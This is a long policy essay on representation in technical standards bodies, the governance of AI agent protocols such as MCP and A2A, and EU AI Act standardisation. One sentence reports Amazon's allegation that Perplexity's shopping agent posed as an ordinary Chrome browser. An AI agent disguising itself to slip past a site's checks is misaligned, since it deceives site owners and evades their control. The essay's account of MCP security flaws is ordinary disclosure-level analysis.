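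Alshadafan found that powerful members still bargained with one another. A country's participation depended heavily on the strength of its electrical industry, not only on the size of its economy. China became as active as the most active members, and a few other emerging economies became more active, but most of the global South remained marginal. Alshadafan lists the place of consumers and women among the IEC's unresolved problems. The dissertation's national data can show, for example, that Kenya voted, but not whether Kenya's delegation had heard from anyone who would use the product.

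A country without an electrical industry is in much the same position as a consumer group, which represents buyers but has few engineers and nothing to license. Four organisations partly funded by the EU face this difficulty in the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). They represent consumers, environmental groups, trade unions and small firms. *The participation of civil society in ETSI* (Volpato and Eliantonio, 2024) draws on ETSI's rules and on interviews with these organisations and ETSI staff in 2020 and 2023.

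ETSI had 948 members in 2021, and 380 of them were manufacturers. It classed the four organisations as "users", along with the carmakers Volkswagen and Renault, because they also use ETSI's standards.

The four organisations won some changes to the rules. ETSI planned two new reserved seats on its board for the November 2023 election, the first for one of the four and the second for a civil society representative. It did not give the organisations the separate category they had asked for.

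The larger reform came from the European Commission, which complained in 2022 that ETSI's rules "allow an uneven voting power to certain corporate interests". It was partly worried about the influence of companies from outside Europe. Under an EU law adopted that December, only national standards bodies can make certain decisions about standards the Commission requests. This removed large companies' votes from those decisions but gave none to the four organisations. Their complaint made the most progress where it matched the Commission's own concerns.

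Volpato and Eliantonio judge that the reforms only partly solved the problem. Their evidence on procedure is good, but they did not compare standards from before and after the reforms. They assume that an inclusive process will produce standards that respond better to society's needs, so their work cannot confirm that assumption.

### Benefits to members and benefits to users

Several datasets on patents, revenue and learning provide fairly strong evidence that members benefit from taking part. Simcoe also cites research in which start-ups that took part in the IETF were more likely to be sold or go public. Successful firms can better afford to attend, so some of the apparent benefit may be a cause of attendance rather than a result of it. But that explanation fits less well with another finding, mentioned by Fiedler and colleagues, that firms with little research of their own learned the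 most.

There is much less evidence that standards serve users better when users take part. The closest is a comparison of many bodies' rules in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005). Bodies oriented towards technology owners demanded fewer concessions from those owners, which suggests that users get better terms where they have more influence. But these bodies also tended to have better standards. Under the theory the paper tests, a firm with a strong technology can choose a body friendly to owners, while a firm with a weak one needs a strict body's approval to convince buyers. Strict rules may therefore be associated with weaker standards without causing them.

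Economic theory does not settle the matter either. Llanes and Poblete (2020), in *Technology Choice and Coalition Formation in Standards Wars*, show that including adopters may restore an efficient result when groups of firms compete to set a standard. Spulber (2016), in *Standard Setting Organizations and Standard Essential Patents*, argues that committees already choose efficiently because the firms with the least market power have the most votes. His argument depends on how a body allocates votes, and ETSI gives more votes to companies with higher turnover.

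In the model by Fiedler and colleagues, the users are firms that build products, and consumers gain when the industry does. The model therefore leaves out people whose interests differ from the industry's, such as pedestrians. The best evidence about such people still comes from single cases, such as the European cyclists' groups whose comments preceded three new bicycle tests. That case suggests that outsiders can probably change a standard's text, but it doesn't show whether the new tests reduce injuries.

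### The case against wider membership

Wider membership can slow a committee down, and delay also harms people. An IETF standard already takes about three years from first draft to publication, according to Ignacio Castro, a researcher at the same session as Perkins. Simcoe's results only partly support this objection to wider membership, because the delays grew with the share of participants from companies, and a charity with no design of its own has less reason to hold out for one. But a charity that objects on principle may have nothing to trade, which can make agreement harder.

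Opening committees to more groups may also bring in people who speak for someone else. For example, a carmaker can easily fit into ETSI's user category, even though the category was meant for another kind of member. In Fiedler and colleagues' model, big manufacturers gain the most when small ones have more say, because the small firms' resistance forces royalties down for everyone. A big manufacturer may therefore campaign for inclusion out of self-interest, and the researchers warn policymakers against trusting it to look after the rest. Public funding doesn't remove the problem. Yog Desai, another speaker at the session, said that an Indian government programme often sent people who mainly represented the government.

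Lack of expertise is the most serious objection in highly technical committees. Someone who cannot understand a discussion of radio interference will not influence it, and Perkins stressed that the necessary knowledge takes years to acquire. A newcomer who can vote but does not understand the subject may follow the most persuasive engineer.

This objection is weaker when a group knows something that the engineers do not. Portugal's delegates needed no knowledge of circuit design to explain that their language uses both the tilde and the circumflex, and one meeting was enough to change the code. The Braille specialists who came to the HTML working group understood markup languages well but lacked influence over the browser makers. A committee can often get knowledge like that of the Portuguese delegates by asking for it early, which is far less of a burden on everyone than a permanent seat.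 Solving a problem like the Braille specialists' takes someone with power over the companies that make the products.

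## Who is setting the protocols for AI agents

AI agents book travel, edit files and buy goods by working with software that other companies wrote. An agent protocol is a shared set of rules for connecting agents to that software. Linking ten agents to a hundred tools could take a thousand separate connectors, one for each pair, but with a protocol it takes 110 programs, one for each agent and each tool. The people who write the protocol also decide how an agent identifies itself, when it must ask permission and what evidence it leaves.

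Each of the two leading protocols began as one company's project. They spread through products that already had many users, much as Mosaic's image tag did, and acquired boards and voting rules only later.

### One request through the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools such as file stores and databases. For example, if a user asks an assistant to delete old drafts from a shared folder, the assistant's app exchanges messages with an MCP server, a small program the storage company runs to make its tools available.

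1. The app asks the server which tools it has. The language model picks one, and the app sends a message with the tool's name and details such as which folder to search.
2. The message also gives the version of the protocol and, usually, the name and version of the app.
3. If the folder is private, the user has already logged in to the storage company and approved the connection. The app sends a token as proof.
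4. Before deleting anything, the server can reply with a question, such as "Delete 3 files?" The app puts this to the user and sends the original request again with the answer.
5. The app can attach tracking labels, which let engineers match the two companies' logs later.

Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, apps "SHOULD identify themselves" (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes). In standards language, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may ignore for a good reason. The name is whatever the developer typed, and it describes the software, not the person using it.

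The server also has no way to check that a person gave the answer in step 4. Under the specification, an app needs the user's informed agreement before it reads data or acts. But *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), which compares agent protocols with those of the internet, points out that the specification leaves the work of getting that agreement to app developers and users. The July version tightened one rule, so a server may now question the user only while handling a request from that user's app. Each company still decides whether to keep its logs and who may see them.

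### One task through Agent2Agent

Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 for agents that have to work with other agents, often ones that belong to another company. Suppose the assistant now has to move a flight, and the airline has its own agent for changes. The exchange would use the four parts of A2A that *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes:

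1. The airline publishes an agent card, which lists what its agent can do and how to reach it.
2. The assistant sends a message in a fixed format asking for the change.
3. The airline's agent opens a task, which moves from submitted to working to completed. The task can also fail, or pause until somebody supplies information or a person authorises the next step.
4. The result, such as a new ticket, is an artifact, which neither agent can alter afterwards.

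Since A2A version 1.0, released in March 2026, the airline can sign its card cryptographically so that the assistant can check that it is genuine. But each agent keeps its own record of the task, and A2A does not create a third. If the passenger wanted Tuesday and the ticket is for Thursday, the two records may differ on who made the mistake. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) argues more generally that neither protocol settles authorisation or accountability by itself.

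A2A is already in use on phones. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei's assistant, Celia, uses it to hand tasks to apps, and Tencent is connecting WeChat so that phone assistants can send messages and start calls for their users. A2A identifies the two agents to each other, but WeChat decides whether to tell the recipient that an assistant sent the message.

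### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which works with A2A, in September 2025. By April 2026, more than 60 payment and finance organisations supported it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The user signs a digital mandate that states what the agent may buy. The shop and the bank can check the signature and keep it as evidence of consent.

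That evidence affects who bears the loss in a dispute. Under card networks' rules, the shop usually has to refund an online purchase that the cardholder denies making, unless the bank authenticated the buyer. A mandate gives the shop a better defence. It also helps a buyer whose agent spent $150 under a mandate for $100. It does little for a buyer whose agent stayed within the limit but ordered the wrong size or fell for a fake shop, because the signature shows that the buyer approved a purchase of that kind. Contracts and consumer law determine who pays in such cases, but what the buyer can prove depends on the mandate's format.

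### How fast the protocols spread

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, adopted MCP in March 2025. This was probably the turning point, since OpenAI could have promoted a protocol of its own. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's release. The internet took about two decades to connect as many computers.

Monthly downloads of MCP's official toolkits had passed 400 million by July 2026, four times the number at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Automated systems often download a new copy each time they build a program, so the figure is a better guide to growth than to the number of users.

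The number of organisations supporting A2A rose from more than 50 at its launch to more than 100 in June 2025 and more than 150 in April 2026. Some of them run it in live products, but support can also mean little more than being named in a press release. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August 2025.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. A2A joined it in August 2026. The foundation had 146 members in February 2026 and 305 by October, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026). What members get depends on what they pay:

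| Tier | Yearly dues | Seats on the Governing Board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight) | $350,000 | One each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One, shared by the whole tier |
| Silver | $5,000–75,000, by number of employees | None |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and public bodies) | Free | None |

These prices, from the Agentic AI Foundation membership page, are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, which all paying members must join. Other companies pay $5,000 to $20,000 more in total. A guaranteed seat costs several times what top-tier membership of a typical consortium did in 2006, even after adjusting for inflation.

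Besides the price, companies face a limit on Platinum places, which the charter caps at eight. The same eight American companies have held them since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bucknall and colleagues compared the foundation with two sister organisations, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation, which both give Silver members one board seat for every ten members, up to three. The Agentic AI Foundation added 33 Silver members in its most recent quarter alone, so under either of those rules its Silver tier would already have all three seats.

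The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho wrote on a W3C mailing list that this looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied that the W3C also charges membership fees, mostly to pay its staff. That is a fair defence of the fees but not of the limit of eight.

The board controls the budget and decides which projects to admit, with advice from a Technical Committee that has one representative from each Platinum member. Anyone may watch the committee's meetings. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, also describes seven working groups, which are open to all members and chaired by Platinum and Gold members. The groups cover subjects including identity, commerce, security and regulation, but none is devoted to accessibility or consumers.

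### Who can change MCP

A small group of maintainers, not the foundation's fee-paying members, votes on the text of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP's governance rules, maintainers hold their places as individuals and keep them if they change employer. Six core maintainers meet every two weeks with two lead maintainers to vote on proposals. The lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, which then need approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's projects company.

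Both lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work at Anthropic, as does at least one core maintainer. Other core maintainers come from AWS and OpenAI. Anthropic therefore still has great influence over a protocol it gave away. The licence allows anyone to copy the specification and start a rival version, but a rival would have few users at first, the disadvantage that Arthur's model describes.

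Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced a process that lets anyone propose a change for free on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but each proposal needs a maintainer to sponsor it. The leaders of MCP's working groups can close proposals that do not fit the project's plans, but they have to give a reason, and the author can appeal to the core maintainers. This is much cheaper than attending ISO meetings, but it suits people who can write a technical specification and already know whom to ask.

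*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) considers the neutral foundation significant mainly because the technology moved to it so early in its life. Bucknall and colleagues are more critical and compare MCP with the IETF. Ten randomly chosen volunteers appoint the IETF's leaders, and a petition from 20 eligible participants can start the process of removing one, whereas MCP's lead maintainers serve for life unless they step down. The IETF is less open in practice than its rules suggest, since the most active tenth of authors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of its drafts in the 2010s. MCP's small group published five versions in 20 months, less time than the IETF usually needs for one standard.

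### The IETF and the W3C

The older standards bodies have mostly taken up questions that affect websites. Since 1994 site owners have used a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away from certain pages, but compliance is voluntary and the file does little to specify how programs may use the content. In 2025 an IETF working group on AI preferences began writing a vocabulary that would let owners state, for example, whether companies may train models on their pages. One of its first two chairs was Mark Nottingham, who wrote the IETF's advice to put end users first.

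Another IETF group began work that year on Web Bot Auth, which would let a website check who runs a visiting program. The operator signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public key the operator publishes. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the early drafts. A site owner could then admit agents from known companies and block the rest, which would protect the site but could shut out a small developer whose agent nobody recognises.

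Engineers from Google and Microsoft began developing WebMCP in a W3C community group in 2025. It lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the user's browser, so the agent can call a "book table" function instead of finding and pressing buttons. Anyone can join a community group for free. But the W3C's mandatory accessibility review applies to specifications on track to become standards, and a community group's reports are not on that track.

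The ITU and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology are also writing standards for agents. Governments that dislike the American protocols can therefore turn to them, though neither body controls the products that made MCP popular.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST, the US government's standards agency, started its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. Its first aim is to support standards that industry writes and to promote American leadership in international standards bodies. The second is to support open-source protocols, partly through grants from the National Science Foundation. The third is research on the security and identity of agents.

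NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* uses the phrase "industry-led" repeatedly and gives "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as a goal. It mentions consumers mainly as people who need enough confidence to adopt agents. In a later presentation, the agency similarly says that its AI centre aims to "support the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy" (NIST, 2026).

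The agency did invite written comments, on agent security until 9 March and on agent identity until 2 April. It also planned online listening sessions from April for people in health care, finance and education, who had to apply by 20 March. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions that early engagement could help them shape the standards before regulators and buyers relied on them. People without a law firm to watch for such notices were less likely to hear about them in time.

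The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviews the security comments sent to NIST and lists Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, two trade associations and a Georgetown research centre among those who wanted NIST to extend its existing guidance instead of creating a new framework. Two other trade groups, TechNet and BSA, also responded, as did the OpenID Foundation, which writes login standards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, sent comments and belongs to a working group at the Agentic AI Foundation.

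NIST has since published Riggs, Hamin and colleagues' (2026) *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these discourage adoption, and that established security practices still apply but need adapting. In October, Bucknall and colleagues listed only the two consultation documents as the initiative's results so far. NIST has also joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an associate, which gives the agency less formal say than Shopify, whose representative took the Gold members' board seat in January.

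### Groups with little say

Many start-ups have joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which companies with fewer than 100 employees can do for $10,000 or less, but small firms have few votes. The choice of who has to make connections secure affects them most. MCP's first login rules, from March 2025, let an unfamiliar app register itself with a server automatically. Many server developers lacked the expertise to do this safely, and a study cited by Bucknall and colleagues found flaws in 96.6 per cent of the servers it tested. Eight months later, in November 2025, the maintainers introduced a simpler method, in which the app publishes a description of itself at a web address. Server developers did not need board seats to get this change.

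Disabled users have no obvious representative, and no organisation named in the foundation's October announcement of new members appears to be a disability group. The choice that affects them is how an agent asks for consent. In the file example, the server sends a short question and the type of answer it expects, so the user's own app can speak the question, enlarge it or send it to a Braille display. MCP Apps, an extension launched in January 2026, lets a server send a finished interface instead, such as a form with buttons, whose accessibility depends on whoever designed it. Tools have to declare these interfaces in advance so that apps can inspect them for security, and apps could check them for accessibility at the same time.

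Website owners are better represented, since Cloudflare, which serves millions of sites, is a Platinum member and active at the IETF. But Cloudflare also sells services to companies that build agents. Owners need a way to recognise an agent and refuse it. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that the agent in its Comet browser posed as an ordinary Chrome browser while shopping on Amazon. Perplexity answered that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as that customer. A small shop with the same complaint could not afford such a lawsuit, so it depends far more on the final versions of Web Bot Auth and the preference vocabulary.

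People who deal with someone else's agent are the hardest to represent because they rarely know in advance that they belong to the group. A receptionist who takes a call from an agent has not installed anything or agreed to any terms. Consumer Reports, which TechIntelPro lists among the foundation's new associates in May 2026, may speak for some of these people, but associates have no vote. MCP and A2A identify software to other software, and neither requires anyone to tell the receptionist that the caller is an agent. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring developers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. An agent can turn down a task in A2A, but neither protocol gives people like the receptionist a standard way to challenge what an agent has done, such as wrongly cancelling a booking.

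Most countries outside the United States, Europe and China also have little representation. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) lists global representation among the gaps in current efforts to make AI systems and rules work together. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation joined the Agentic AI Foundation and took a board seat. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation* presents this as a way to bring in the needs of low-income countries. The Gates Foundation is also sponsoring a developers' meeting in Nairobi. Its board representative has more influence than a single Kenyan start-up would, but Kenyan developers cannot vote that person out.

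These countries have most at stake in payments. The first version of AP2 covered cards and left bank-transfer systems such as India's UPI and Brazil's Pix for later, although many people in the two countries pay this way. Tool names matter less, because users normally see a tool's title, which can be in any script. For the names themselves, MCP's specification advises developers to use unaccented Latin letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, much like the old rule for host names. MCP's designers had Unicode from the start, but it did not exist when the host-name rule was written.

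### Agents that read accessibility markup

Disabled people may benefit from agents without having had much part in designing them. An agent can navigate a web page by looking at a screenshot or by reading the accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page that the browser prepares for screen readers. The tree lists each heading, link, button and form field with its name, which is easier for a language model to use than a screenshot. Microsoft's Playwright MCP server, a popular tool for controlling browsers, uses the accessibility tree. In 2025 OpenAI advised website owners to add the labels that screen readers use, because the agent in its Atlas browser also relied on them.

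Blind users and their allies spent decades getting accessibility labels into web standards, and developers of AI agents could then use those labels for free. Because agents use the labels, a shop that ignored blind customers now has a commercial reason to label its buttons. Accessibility campaigners have rarely been able to offer site owners such a direct incentive.

The incentive has had no visible effect so far. WebAIM's average number of errors per home page rose between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, although the later survey took place only months after OpenAI's advice. The benefit may also be temporary. Agents are getting better at reading screenshots, and WebMCP would let a site offer agents a separate set of tools without labelling its buttons. Blind users would then benefit only if their own assistants could use those tools reliably.

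### What a change to MCP costs today

The July 2026 revision was MCP's largest. Previously, an app had to open a session, and the server replied with a session number that the app attached to every later request. A company running three copies of its server had to route each user back to the copy that issued the number, or give all three a shared memory. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the draft, a tool search for "otters" used to take two messages, the first just to open the session, and now takes one, which any copy of the server can answer.

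The maintainers fixed the draft on 21 May and published the final version on 28 July, which gave developers about ten weeks to test it. Developers had to rewrite programs that relied on session numbers or on an experimental feature for long tasks. The programming site Real Python (2026) called it MCP's most disruptive month since the launch. But the four main toolkits supported the new version on the day it came out, and large cloud providers followed within days, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. If each server took one day to update, 70,000 servers would need about 300 working years, but this was manageable because the work was spread across thousands of companies.

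MCP as a whole is therefore not locked in. But the companies that run the largest servers wanted this change, and it saved them money. Security researchers did not get a change they proposed. In April 2026 the firm OX Security reported that when MCP starts a server on the user's own computer, it passes a command to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can alter the app's settings could run any program. One proposed fix would have let apps start only verified servers. Anthropic replied that the protocol assumes those settings are trustworthy and that app developers should protect them. The original design stayed because the fix would have broken the way every existing server of this type starts.

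Choices that existing programs depend on are becoming entrenched fastest. The maintainers formally deprecated automatic registration in July, but the new rules require at least a year between deprecation and removal. Automatic registration, which was flawed on nearly every server tested, will therefore have lasted at least 28 months by the time it is removed. The rule protects small developers, who cannot rewrite their software at ten weeks' notice, but it also slows every future correction.

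The maintainers wrote that they do not intend breaking changes to be the norm. They expect new features to arrive as extensions, which work only when the app and the server both support them. The MCP Apps extension spread quickly because ChatGPT and Claude adopted it. A disclosure or appeals feature would need similar backing. Without it, the feature would end up like longdesc, the optional image description that browsers never properly supported.

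MCP's maintainers could still add disclosure between programs to the core protocol with little work. Every request already has a place for the app's name, so they could make that field compulsory and add another stating whether a person had approved the action. An app could fill in either field falsely, but a server could refuse requests that left them blank, and a false entry would be evidence in a dispute.

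## Civil society and small firms in the European AI Act standards

No law gives anyone a seat on the boards that run the main agent protocols. In the European Union, however, Regulation 1025/2012 requires Europe's standards bodies to help small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups take part in writing standards, and EU grants fund organisations that represent them. The regulation applies to the standards for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, but critics say large companies still dominate the work.

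### How a standard gains legal force

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to control a medical device. The maker must use suitable data, achieve appropriate accuracy and let a person oversee the system. The Act contains no figures or test procedures for these duties. Harmonised standards supply the details, as they have in other EU product law since 1985.

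A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants can follow a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. The software is then presumed to conform with the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. The firm may use its own method instead, but then it has to prove that the method satisfies the Act. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that most high-risk systems outside existing product laws need only be certified by their maker. A harmonised standard may therefore be the only detailed checklist that anybody applies before such software reaches employers.

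A standard reaches that point in five steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the standards bodies. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and revised the request in 2025. The original covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.
2. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, nominate experts to a committee. CEN and CENELEC set up theirs, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. Its working groups write the drafts.
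3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through the national bodies.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and lists it in the Official Journal.

A country's position depends on who attends its national committee. ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), written with several standards bodies and interest groups, found that 57 per cent of European national bodies had permanent places for small firms and civil society in their governing or advisory groups, while 27 per cent had no such arrangement.

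Governments have more say before and after the drafting than during it. According to the *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024), they take part, through an EU committee, in the yearly work programme, the requests for standards and the listing of finished standards. The Commission has seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, who explain the law and point out problems but do not draft or vote.

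### Counting the experts

JTC 21's online platform shows which national body nominated each expert but not who employs them, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, had to identify the employers itself. According to *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), it counted 143 members, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies. These 78 people made up 55 per cent of the total, and almost a quarter of the 78 represented American companies. *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, another summary of the count, gives 23 academics and 13 people from civil society.

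The committee's own March 2025 survey seems to contradict this. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21.

Both figures could be right. In the campaigners' count, 65 of the 143 people (45 per cent) worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the figure would have been 62 per cent. So the result may depend on whether consultants, who do not have to name their clients, count as independent. The survey also relied on self-reporting, and the Commission did not say how many experts replied.

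Neither count measures influence, because members can attend without contributing much, as many do in 3GPP. Lewis and colleagues write that most participation comes from large multinationals with teams of experienced specialists, while people from small firms, charities and universities struggle to keep up. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, had similarly identified time, cost and specialised knowledge as barriers in its 2023 study of civil society and AI standards.

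The Commission defended the strong presence of industry by saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. These are good reasons to include engineers, but weaker reasons to leave them to decide how many qualified applicants a hiring system may wrongly reject, because engineers have no special knowledge of how much error is fair.

Standards bodies are also poorly suited to questions of rights and ethics. Their guidelines keep legal compliance out of the standards, and Lewis and colleagues note that such questions tend to end up in technical reports that nobody has to follow.

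### The four funded organisations

The four organisations that the EU funds are the same ones that ETSI classes as users. The grants in this table are yearly averages for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part:

| Organisation | Represents | EU grant | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions |
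| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness |
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |

The total is about €4.2 million. ETUC's grant, which has to cover subjects from machinery to AI, is not much more than one Platinum member pays the Agentic AI Foundation each year. According to *Identifying need and proposing a feasible standard*, ANEC covers its experts' travel and living expenses but pays them no salary or fee, so they have to volunteer their time unless somebody else pays for it.

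The four organisations may join any CEN or CENELEC committee or working group without applying, and in the working groups their experts can propose and dispute wording on equal terms with the other experts. The organisations can also give a formal opinion on a draft at the public enquiry or the final vote, but only the national bodies vote. If a trade union expert loses an argument in a working group, ETUC can record its objection, but it needs to persuade national bodies to vote the same way.

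Their clearest achievements so far are procedural. SBS and ETUC proposed the task group on inclusiveness, which began work in January 2023 and has since published ten newsletters and organised the survey of members. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission listed posts, meetings and grants, but gave no example of any of the four changing the wording of an AI standard.

Civil society groups and small firms may still have influenced the standards, but outsiders cannot tell who changed what because JTC 21's working documents are confidential. By contrast, the European cyclists' influence on the driverless-car rules could be traced because the Commission had published a draft. SBS also led the working group responsible for quality management, the subject of the first AI Act standard to take legal effect. A convenor has some control over a group's agenda and pace but must seek consensus and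 cannot simply write in what small firms want.

### Texts from the international committee

Europe's participation rights do not extend to the international bodies that supply many of its standards. ISO and the IEC run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, which began developing standards in 2018, three years before JTC 21 existed. JTC 21 may adopt SC 42's texts directly, which saves time and lets exporters follow one document everywhere.

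International texts are already common in European law. The ECOS report calculates that about 40 per cent of the European standards cited in support of EU legislation are identical or nearly identical to an ISO or IEC publication. For these texts, the four funded organisations have far less influence:

- They must apply separately to each ISO or IEC committee, whose national members vote on whether to admit them. Some committees have turned down ECOS, ETUC and SBS.
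- Once admitted, they may comment on drafts, but they have no vote and no right to give a formal opinion.
- When a draft goes through the European and international procedures at the same time, they can comment in Europe, but cannot attend the ISO or IEC meetings that settle the comments.

By the time an international text reaches a European committee, delegates from around the world have usually agreed on it. Reopening it in Europe would lose the main benefit of adopting it. According to ISO's data, consumer representatives make up less than 1 per cent of the people recorded in its technical bodies. Lewis and colleagues add that weaker European groups have even less influence in a worldwide membership.

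JTC 21 could not simply adopt SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. The Commission concluded that following it would not meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the two define "risk" differently. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. For the firm selling hiring software, a lawsuit or a lost customer is a risk in ISO's sense, but the Act requires the firm to consider first the applicant whom its software unfairly rejects.

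The Commission's lawyers and technical staff therefore protected applicants on this point, whether or not anyone from a trade union was present when SC 42 wrote its text. A check by a public authority may help an absent group more than a seat without a vote would. But it depends on officials noticing the problem, and the Commission cannot rewrite the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements.

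### Confidential drafts and paid-for standards

Critics of a standard need to be able to read it, but CEN and CENELEC rely on selling standards for income, and their rules keep working documents within the bodies involved in the work. Their code of conduct also bars experts who pass on what they heard in a meeting from revealing, without consent, who said it or whom that person works for. The European Commission cited the same code as a sign of transparency in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025).

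In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. ISO and the IEC responded with a court case. Lewis and colleagues think this case makes it uncertain whether standards bodies can keep paying for their work through sales. Access can also be slow. The European Commission's *Your confirmatory application for access to documents under Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2025) concerns a request, made on 31 May 2024, for copies of standards. The Commission decided the applicant's appeal about eleven months later.

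The ruling has a larger gap for groups that want to change a standard. The Commission holds that a standard becomes part of the law only when it appears in the Official Journal, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants. Apart from the public enquiry, people therefore gain a right to read the text only after they can no longer influence it. Small firms may also have to buy a standard before they can judge whether to follow it.

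In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission should publish experts' affiliations, open up minutes and working documents, and make consultants disclose their clients. It also suggested rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such rules would exclude every company that makes AI systems. That is a sound objection to banning conflicts of interest, but requiring people to disclose them would exclude nobody. Large companies still attend IETF and 3GPP meetings even though both bodies publish who attends.

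In April 2026, the European Ombudsman pointed out in a letter to the Commission that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes and participant lists (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). In her decision of 25 November 2026, she found no maladministration, because the Commission follows the drafting and reviews the results before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made suggestions for doing so, but none of this obliges JTC 21 to publish a list of members.

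### Missed deadlines and a smaller drafting group

The standards are late. The Commission's first request set a deadline of April 2025, more than a year before most high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail, the overall structure and the way the standards fitted together.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards. A small group of experts who were already active would finish the six most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups for comment. Standards that passed the public enquiry could be published without a separate final vote.

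Both measures left fewer participants with a say. Unpaid consumer experts who had followed a draft in the evenings were less likely to get a place in the small group or have the free days to accept one. Skipping the final vote also removed one of the two stages at which the funded organisations can give a formal opinion. They could still give one at the enquiry, but drafters change the text in response to enquiry comments, and the organisations then had no formal way to object to those changes.

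CEN and CENELEC had a reasonable case for haste when they made the decision, because companies had less than ten months until the duties began. A large company can pay lawyers to interpret the Act without a standard, but a ten-person firm usually cannot. Small firms therefore had good reason to want the standards quickly, as well as a say in them. The people the Act protects also lose out when its duties start late.

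In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk duties until standards or similar guidance were ready, with fixed dates as a backstop. Companies in JTC 21 would then have had an incentive to hold up standards, because each month of delay could have postponed the duties by a month. The final version sets fixed dates instead. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval in June. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include hiring software, now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The other high-risk date is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

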